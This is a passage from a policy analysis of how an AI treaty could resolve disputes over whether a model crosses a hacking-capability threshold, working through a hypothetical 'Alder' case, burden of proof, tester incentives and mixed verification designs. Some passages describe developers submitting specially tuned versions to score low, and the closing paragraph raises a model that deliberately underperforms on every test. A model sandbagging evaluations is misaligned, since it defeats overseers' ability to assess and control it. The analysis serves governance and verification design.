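| Challenge inspection | One state asks, unless 31 council members stop it | Inspectors on the facts; the council on whether the host broke the rules |
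| Panel advised by experts | As the treaty provides | The panel, or an appeal body if there is one |
| Arbitration | Both states agree, in the treaty or for the case | The tribunal, though a state may ignore it |
| International Court of Justice | Both states agree, in the treaty or for the case | The court; the UN Security Council can enforce its judgment |

Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and each can veto enforcement by the Security Council. A powerful member can also stop a standing court from working. The WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. An AI treaty should therefore give its panel jurisdiction in advance and name someone to fill any empty seat.

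### What the AI treaty drafts say

MIRI's September 2025 draft, on If Anyone Builds It, borrows from the chemical convention and shortens its deadlines. Several of its articles affect disputes:

- Article IV lets the agency reject a training run if its staff don't get enough access to the data. It can extend its review any number of times, but a state can appeal against excessive delay to the agency's director or its council.
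- Article X, on short-notice inspections, requires the requesting state as well as the host to approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.
- Article XI gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to answer it. The council can then ask the agency's staff for documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.
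- Article XII lets the council apply the same penalties to a state that misused force against an AI project.
- Article XIII, on the agency's own tests, gives an objecting state no right to demand a second one.
- Article XV lets a state leave with 12 months' notice. Before it goes, it must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips.

Article XI sets no deadline for the council's decision and has no rule for when two tests give different results. It also does not stop a council member from voting on its own case. The draft has no penalty for false accusations and no appeal to a court or arbitrator. A dispute over Alder would therefore end in a vote of 15 governments, including the American and Chinese ones.

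The November draft by Scher and colleagues also commits its members to resolve disputes under Article XI. But any new decision requires the agreement of both the United States and China, so neither could lose a case against the other.

These gaps exist partly because MIRI's drafts use computation thresholds, so they are written more for disputes about hidden chips than about test scores. A treaty with a capability threshold would need a procedure for both kinds of dispute.

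### The Alder dispute from start to finish

Suppose a treaty covers any model that succeeds in at least 20% of its attempts to break into a well-defended company network. The treaty lets the tester choose the computing budget and the software used to run the model. The American institute tests a model called Alder with up to $50 of computing per run and software that keeps only the model's own notes. Alder succeeds once in 30 attempts, and the institute finds that the treaty doesn't cover it.

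Chinese testers reach the public version of Alder through a company in a third country. They spend up to $200 per run and use software that also keeps the model's earlier reasoning. On their own simulated network, Alder succeeds in nine of 30 attempts.

**Clarification (days 0 to 10).** China sends the treaty body its objection and its test logs. The United States has ten days to answer, and replies that the Chinese network may have been easier and that China can't prove which version of Alder it used. Both are fair points, so the dispute continues.

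**Exchange of test records (days 11 to 20).** Neither side reveals its tasks, but each lists its software, its budget and the reason every run ended. The American records show that 17 of the 29 failed runs stopped because they had used up their $50 budget. The low budget may therefore explain much of the difference, but the two sides also used different software and networks.

**Joint test (days 21 to 35).** Testers from both countries meet at the developer's data centre and use a network that a third country's institute has supplied. They try both budgets with both kinds of software, 30 times each:

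| | Up to $50 per run | Up to $200 per run |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps only its own notes | 1 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Also keeps its earlier reasoning | 3 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

Each combination gives a result close to what its user had found, so both institutes had reported their results honestly. But with eight successes in 30, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 12% to 46%, so Alder might still be below the threshold. The United States adds that the treaty never required such a generous setup.

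**Neutral retest (days 36 to 50).** Testers from two countries that both sides accept check Alder's fingerprint and repeat the strongest setup 200 times. The computing costs at most

200 × $200 = $40,000

If each run takes about 15 hours and the testers do 20 at a time, 200 runs take a little over six days. Alder succeeds in 54 of them, or 27%, with an interval of about 21% to 34%, so luck is no longer a good explanation for a result above 20%.

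**Decision (days 51 to 60).** The case goes to three experts, one chosen by each side and a chair drawn by lot from the agreed list. They interpret "can" in the treaty to include whatever a customer could make Alder do with software and money that are easy to obtain. Since $200 is not much for a serious attacker, they find that the treaty covers Alder. The treaty's council can overturn the finding only by a three-quarters vote that excludes the United States and China.

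Sixty days would be quick for a dispute between states, but an AI developer can release a new model in that time. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only 59 days after GLM-5.2. The finding should therefore also apply to later models trained from Alder's weights, until a new test shows otherwise. The American institute should also recheck its other close decisions with the stronger setup.

The United States could still leave the treaty to avoid the result. Finke recommends letting states withdraw from an AI agreement in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. A 60-day procedure would finish before the notice ran out, so the United States would leave with an impartial finding against it.

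### Who has to prove what

If Alder had succeeded only 44 times in the neutral retest, its measured rate would have been 22%, with an interval of about 17% to 28%, so the true rate could have been on either side of the 20% threshold. The treaty would then cover Alder if the United States had to prove that the rate was below 20%, but not if China had to prove that it was above.

If the objecting state carries the whole burden of proof, the home state can limit foreign testers to the public version of the model, leave the filters on and then complain that their evidence is weak. Putting the whole burden on the home state would let a rival government object to every new model without evidence and make the home state's institute spend its time answering the objections.

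Splitting the burden of proof would work better. The objecting state should have to show good reason for doubt, such as logs of several successful runs or a serious fault in the original test. The home state should then have to prove that the model is below the threshold, because it can order the developer to provide access and the objecting state can't. This goes further than the ICJ did in the Corfu Channel case, where Britain could rely on inference but still had to prove its claim, so states would need to write this rule into the treaty.

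The chemical convention lets the council consider charging a state for an inspection it requested abusively. A similar charge would do little to deter abusive objections to an AI model. If Alder earned $5 million a day and an objection kept it off the market for 60 days, its developer would lose $300 million, while the objecting state would risk a $40,000 bill for computing. Limiting the number of objections a state can have open at once would do more to prevent abuse. A state that repeatedly made baseless objections could also lose the right to have the models it objects to treated as covered while its objections are pending.

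Limits on inspections can also protect countries that cheat. A country with hundreds of data centres could accept 20 inspections a year under MIRI's draft and still hide a great deal. The treaty body should be able to exceed the limit when it has strong evidence from another source, such as a whistleblower.

### The model's status during the dispute

If the treaty doesn't cover Alder until the dispute is decided, delay helps the United States. It could ask for more time, object to the experts and send incomplete logs while the developer sells the model and trains the next one. If all the treaty's duties apply from the first day, delay helps China, which could hold back an American product by repeatedly raising new technical questions.

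The states could leave this to a court such as the ICJ, which can order temporary measures, but a state might not obey in time. In March 1999 the ICJ told the United States to take all measures at its disposal to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, while the court heard Germany's case. Arizona executed him the same day. Two years later, the court ruled that such orders are binding. Writing interim duties into the treaty would avoid the need for a hasty order.

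Some of these duties could apply before the decision. From the first day of a justified objection, Alder's developer could be required to secure the weights, report incidents and postpone any wider release. Existing customers could keep using the model until the decision, unless early evidence showed an urgent danger. These limits would reduce the risk to the world if the objection proved right, at some expense to the developer if it didn't.

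The treaty should also penalize a state that causes a delay. If the United States missed the ten-day deadline, all the duties would begin. If China failed to send its logs on time, the interim duties would lapse. If the testing body was late, the interim duties could continue for a short fixed period, and after that only with the panel's approval.

### Refusing access

States seldom refuse all inspectors, but they may reject a particular one. Daily Sabah reported that in 2021 Syria denied a visa to one OPCW inspector, and the organisation declined to send its team. Syria could still claim to be cooperating with the other inspectors. An AI treaty could prevent this tactic by letting each side veto a few testers when the list is drawn up, but none once a dispute has begun.

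The OPCW's members had already punished Syria that April for failing to correct earlier violations. According to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, the members took away Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the council and to hold office in the organisation, but left all its obligations in place. The penalty didn't make Bashar al-Assad's government cooperate. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria got its rights back in July 2026, after that government had fallen.

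An AI treaty could attach a more direct consequence to refusal. If the United States refused the neutral testers access to Alder, the panel would treat the model as covered because the United States, as the home state, had not met its burden of proof. The panel wouldn't have to decide whether the refusal proved anything, which was the difficulty with Britain's naval orders.

Both sides could abuse this rule. China might demand Alder's full weights, expecting the United States to refuse, and then win by default. The treaty body should therefore decide the minimum access for each test, and only a refusal of that minimum should count. The United States might accept having a secret military system labelled a covered model to keep foreign testers away from it. It would gain from this if covered models faced few inspections. A refusal should therefore trigger the treaty's strictest duties, including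 checks at the data centre.

Some delays have legitimate reasons. In 2025, the OPCW and Syria's new authorities postponed a visit to a military site because they couldn't guarantee the inspectors' safety, and the team went in January 2026 (OPCW, 2026). The OPCW had told the authorities to keep the undeclared items there secure and in place until then. A developer whose data centre had broken down could likewise get extra time, provided it had already published Alder's fingerprint and preserved its logs.

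### If the weights are public

If Alder had been an open-weight model, the two institutes would not have argued about access or versions and could have gone straight to comparing setups. Testers in other countries could also have published their own results, which might have made the neutral retest unnecessary.

The case for putting the burden of proof on the home state would also be weaker, since both sides could gather the same evidence. The treaty could reasonably require the objecting state to prove that the model is above the threshold, unless the developer had withheld special software that raised the model's score.

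Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so China might train Alder to be better at hacking and then report a success rate of 40%. The United States would reply that China had tested a different model. The treaty should specify how much retraining is allowed before a test, for example by capping its cost at what a criminal group could afford.

Interim duties would achieve much less once people had downloaded copies of the model. The developer could still postpone new versions, and companies hosting the model could restrict access. The treaty should therefore also allow objections before release, when the dispute would proceed like the one over the closed Alder.

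## Interests, access, capacity and legitimacy compared

In the Alder dispute, two institutes got different results because they used different budgets and software. Testers can also disagree about the same evidence, because a mistake in one direction would hurt one of them more than the other. Negotiators choosing a tester therefore have to consider what it stands to lose from each kind of mistake (its interests). They also need to know whether it can examine the model closely enough (access), whether it has the staff and money to test well (capacity), and whether other states will accept its findings (legitimacy).

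### How sure a tester needs to be

Suppose a tester has examined Alder and puts the chance that it is above the threshold at p. Let F be the tester's loss from a wrongly covered model and M its loss from a missed one. If it calls Alder covered, its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it leaves Alder out, its expected loss is p × M. Calling Alder covered is the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

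*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for programs that sort cases into two classes. A bank following it can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* applies the same reasoning to trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 0.9. In a civil case where both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

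Only the ratio of F to M matters, so the units are arbitrary. A developer pays for the treaty's duties, while most of the harm from a missed model falls on strangers. A rival state has these interests the other way round. The figures below are illustrations, not measurements:

| Tester | F | M | Calls the model covered if p is above | Decision at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | Not covered |
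| Home state | 7 | 3 | 0.7 | Not covered |
| International staff | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | Not covered |
| Rival state | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | Covered |

At p = 0.4, the developer expects to lose 5.4 by calling Alder covered and 0.4 by leaving it out. The rival state expects to lose 0.6 by calling it covered and 3.6 by leaving it out. Both are honest, and another test that left p at 0.4 would not reduce their disagreement.

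The home state is the hardest to place. It gains tax revenue and military advantages from a successful developer, but a missed model could also attack its own networks. The American government's wish to stay ahead of China raises its F. In June 2026, its alarm about hacking raised M enough that it restricted two Anthropic models. A home state could therefore fall anywhere from near the developer's position to below 0.5.

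International staff have no product to sell and no rival to hold back, so a cutoff of 0.5 is a natural starting point for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this cutoff minimises the expected number of mistakes. That is the right aim only if both kinds of mistake are equally serious. At 0.5, the staff would side with Alder's developer. If negotiators thought missing a model was three times as bad as wrongly covering one, the cutoff would be 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, and the same staff would call Alder covered.

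A treaty should therefore state how sure a tester has to be, or each tester will apply its own standard. Testers should also report their estimate of p with their decision, so that a reviewer can see whether two institutes disagree about Alder or about which mistake is worse.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only losses from mistakes, but a developer also loses by taking on the treaty's duties when its model really is above the threshold. If the developer loses 9 from being covered, whether or not the model is above the threshold, and 1 from a missed model, it will never declare a model covered, however high p is. A fine can change this, but at p = 0.4 the expected fine would have to raise the developer's loss from a missed model above 9 / 0.4 = 22.5.

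A rival state may likewise gain from holding back a competitor's model that is below the threshold. Its F is then negative, and it will call every model covered, whatever the evidence. Elkan excludes such cases by assuming that a wrong label is always worse than a right one. Treaty drafters can't assume that, so they have a further reason to limit how many objections a state can have open at once.

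Developers can also have a reason to exaggerate their models' capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research in which outside testers often got substantially lower scores than developers had reported. It also describes how Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking that differed substantially from the version it released. Meta wanted a high score, but a developer facing treaty duties could submit a specially tuned version to get a low one, unless testers checked the model's fingerprint to confirm that it matched the released version.

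The formula also takes p as given, although a tester's interests can distort the evidence behind it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured this effect in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Independent technicians repeated a sample of the readings and found that 29% of the audits had falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably attracted less attention than very low ones. Plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors had probably not taken them all.

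The researchers then ran an experiment on 473 plants. For a random half, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had technicians recheck 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. False passes fell by 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better recruitment doesn't explain the result. But the researchers tested the changes together, so it's unclear which mattered most.

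These results support paying AI auditors from a levy and having an independent body assign them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside companies, including full control over what they write, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and no payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues add that a lead auditor should hold no shares in the audited company. These rules remove some reasons to slant a result, but only a recheck can show that an auditor has done so. Rechecking an AI test is harder than repeating a pollution reading, because the score depends on how much effort the tester puts into eliciting the model's capabilities.

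Two probability estimates of 0.4 can also rest on very different amounts of evidence. A tester might reach that figure after two days of black-box questions or after a month of access to the weights. More testing could easily change the first estimate but probably not the second. Some legal scholars argue that a court should have reasonably complete evidence before it decides, whatever the probability. A treaty could similarly require a minimum amount of testing before anyone can clear a model.

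### The four arrangements side by side

The ratings in this table are judgements, and many of the cases behind them come from outside AI:

| Who tests | Interests | Access | Capacity | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Poor: Boeing's staff preferred to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which meant less scrutiny | Very good: OpenAI could retrain gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible | Good: few outside groups could have repeated the gpt-oss experiment | Poor: China grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did |
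| A national institute | Mixed: the NSA already uses versions of Mythos, a kind of model it may have to assess | Mixed: the EU's AI Office can demand weights, but the UK's AISI cannot | Mixed: AISI could build the Zero Energy network, but most countries have no institute | Poor with rivals: the US government withheld all 30 records on its framework |
| Rival states | Opposed: the United States and Russia never settled their dispute over converted launchers and bombers | Fragile: Russia refused to restart New START inspections in 2022 | Good for counting: the two sides carried out 328 inspections | Limited: NATO took over four years to endorse the American finding on the 9M729 in full |
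| An international body | Fairly neutral, but US intelligence reportedly used the UN's Iraq inspections as cover | Weak against refusal: North Korea kept the IAEA out of two sites | Fragile: the OPCW is missing about a quarter of its annual budget | Good: 193 states have accepted the OPCW's inspections |

The testers with the best access to a model tend to have the strongest conflicts of interest. International staff are more neutral than developers, but they need the cooperation of both the developer and its home state to get access. Giving a neutral tester access is more promising than trying to make a developer neutral, because a treaty can require a developer to open its model to outsiders but can't make it indifferent to the result.

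Money can solve much of the capacity problem. Running a test like Zero Energy is cheap, but hiring people who can build one takes time. The OPCW's shortage of money shows that a large member can also take capacity away.

Legitimacy depends on procedure as well as skill. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that technical soundness is not enough for the analyses governments use to set thresholds, and that people must also see the process as independent and open to challenge. The NSA may be the best American tester of AI models' hacking ability, but nobody outside the US government can challenge its findings. A less skilled body with an appeal procedure might settle more disputes. But legitimacy is dangerous without capacity, because a trusted body with weak testers would clear dangerous models and other states would believe it.

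### Two studies of how to divide the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine systems for auditing risky industries. Eight are American, including those for aviation, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The ninth covers large online platforms in the EU. The paper divides an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. These steps roughly correspond to choosing a test, running it and declaring the result.

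Public bodies did more of the auditing where the possible harm to outsiders was severe or uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. Private auditors did most of it for radio devices, where the dangers are smaller and better understood. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need the weights or other deep access. Private auditors under public oversight could check a company's management, most of its security and its model's scores on simple black-box benchmarks.

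They expect this to take hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU. Based partly on answers from 11 specialists, they estimate that one kind of demanding test on one model could soon occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. If the EU had 30 covered models and tested each of them once a year, it would need between

30 × 10 / 12 = 25 and 30 × 100 / 12 = 250

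full-time testers for that kind of test alone. The AI Office had 38 people working on AI safety in July 2026.

Stein and colleagues show how governments divide the work, but they state that they did not directly measure whether the division is effective or establish what makes it so. Aviation is among their cases with the most public involvement, yet the FAA had delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing. The researchers are also unsure which industries AI most resembles. On a scale from 1 to 3 that averages the conditions they studied, they place advanced AI between 1.7 and 2.86, while company accounts score 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. If AI belonged at the bottom of that range, the case for direct public testing would be much weaker.

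Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, ask who should write the tests. They compare four approaches:

- A government institute can write a test alone, which protects secrets and keeps companies at a distance but costs a lot.
- It can hire specialists to work with it, as AISI did with SpecterOps for Zero Energy. This adds expertise but takes more coordination.
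- Governments or companies can fund outside groups to work independently, which encourages new methods but makes quality harder to control.
- AI companies can write the tests themselves. They have the expertise and the models, but also a conflict of interest.

The abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing between these approaches, but the text numbers only eight. Four concern the risk: the expertise needed, the secrecy of the information, the urgency, and whether those writing the test have a reason to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access it needs, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else can check that it works. Governments would first identify who can write a test and then choose the most suitable candidate.

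Thurnherr and colleagues would have government institutes test whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, using deep access and possibly classified information. For black-box tests of hacking, they would fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to write tests that others can verify. Their proposal, which grew out of a workshop, offers a reasoned way to make these choices but no data on whether tests chosen this way are more accurate.

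Neither group was writing with treaties in mind. Stein and colleagues looked at civilian audits within one jurisdiction, where a public body is independent of the company it examines. In a treaty dispute, that same body works for one of the two sides. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading developers might write and run the most critical tests for other countries' institutes. This could save allies a lot of work, but under a treaty it would put American agencies back in charge of testing American models.

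Both studies support giving different parts of the work to different bodies. One drawback is that the people who run a test or interpret its results may need to know in detail how others built it.

### Mixed designs and how they fail

A treaty could go further and divide the five powers between countries. The table shows three ways to do it:

| Power | Retest on objection | International test, run at home | Checks built into chips |
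|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Member states | Member states | Member states |
| Choosing the test | The home state's institute | An international body | An international body |
| Running the test | The developer, then the home state's institute | The home state's institute, with a foreign observer | The developer, on chips that record the test |
| Declaring the result | The home state | The international body | The international body, from the chips' records |
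| Reviewing the result | International testers, if another state objects | A panel of experts | International auditors, if another state objects |

Under retest on objection, a model is covered if its developer declares that it is. Otherwise the home state's institute tests it, and international testers examine only the cases that another state disputes. This reduces the work for international testers, who are scarce, but it leaves the early decisions to the developer and its home state, which have the most reason to exclude the model.

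Suppose a model really is above the threshold. Its developer leaves it out 60% of the time, and the home state's institute then clears it 40% of the time. Another state objects in 30% of those cases, and the international retest misses 10% of the models it examines. The chance that the treaty never covers the model is

0.6 × 0.4 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 17.5%

If at least one state always objected, the chance would fall to 2.4%. The main weakness is therefore that other states may not object, either because they know too little about a closed model or because they depend on American chips and do not dare to.

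The treaty body could also retest 20% of cleared models at random, the same share as in Gujarat. This would catch some models that nobody had disputed, but it would lower the overall chance of a miss only to about 14.5%. Any larger improvement would require institutes to test more carefully because they expected a recheck.

The calculation assumes that the testers make mistakes independently. If they all used the same faulty software, like the setup that gave GLM-5.3 its first score of 3.8%, they could all miss the same model. Three agreeing results would then look like strong evidence even though they came from a single mistake. The international testers should therefore build their own setup instead of reusing the home state's.

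*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes safeguards for private AI evaluators in the United States that would also strengthen this design. Evaluators would record their questions and methods before testing. If a company refused them information, it would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. A panel that took no part in the original evaluation would review disputed findings, and a protected reserve would pay for the review. Evaluators could report that they had insufficient evidence, so that a company could not pass by withholding it.

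A decision on whether the treaty covers a model can't end at "insufficient evidence", because the treaty either applies or doesn't. If the evidence is insufficient, the model should count as covered, as it would if its home state had refused access. The arbitrator would also have less power over states than over companies. A national court can force a company to obey a ruling, but China rejected the South China Sea ruling.

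Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each finding to one version of a system and require a new assessment when the developer updates it. This is sound advice for judging safety in a particular use, but a finding on whether the treaty covers a model should carry over to new versions, as in the Alder dispute.

**An international body writes the test, and the home state's institute runs it.** The body sets the tasks and the minimum effort, so the institute can't choose an easy test, and the weights stay in the country. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors could watch a developer's tests when secure hardware isn't available, which would improve on self-reporting. Inspectors could watch the institute's tests in the same way.

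The observer's nationality would matter. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, proposes Australia as a country that could verify AI agreements. Australia has its own testing institute, but China might well object because Australia is a close military ally of the United States. States would probably need observers from several countries, so that each side could accept at least one.

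This design can also fail if the tasks leak to the developer. Controlling who sees a test is hard even without a treaty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recounts that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Under a treaty, this would have been enough to discredit the result, even though it doesn't show that OpenAI misused the material. The international body would have to record everyone who had seen a task and replace tasks regularly.

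*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a multilateral body that would negotiate safety standards, verify compliance through checks built into AI chips and send auditors when a state disputes the result. The chips would report facts such as how much computation was used in training, how many weights the model has and whether the developer completed the required safety tests. Because the checks would happen locally, the developer would not have to hand its model to foreigners.

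Such records could settle most coverage decisions under a computation threshold. Under a capability threshold, they could prove that the developer had run a test but not that it had seriously tried to draw out the model's abilities. States would also have to trust the chips, which is difficult after the TEE.fail attack. If the auditors came only after an objection, this design would share the first one's weakness, which is that nobody might object.

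Dividing the powers protects against a tester who would prefer not to find a dangerous ability, but it does much less against a model that underperforms in every test. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced system. The developer, the home state and the international body could then all test such a model honestly and still clear it. A computation threshold could still cover the model, because it doesn't depend on test results.
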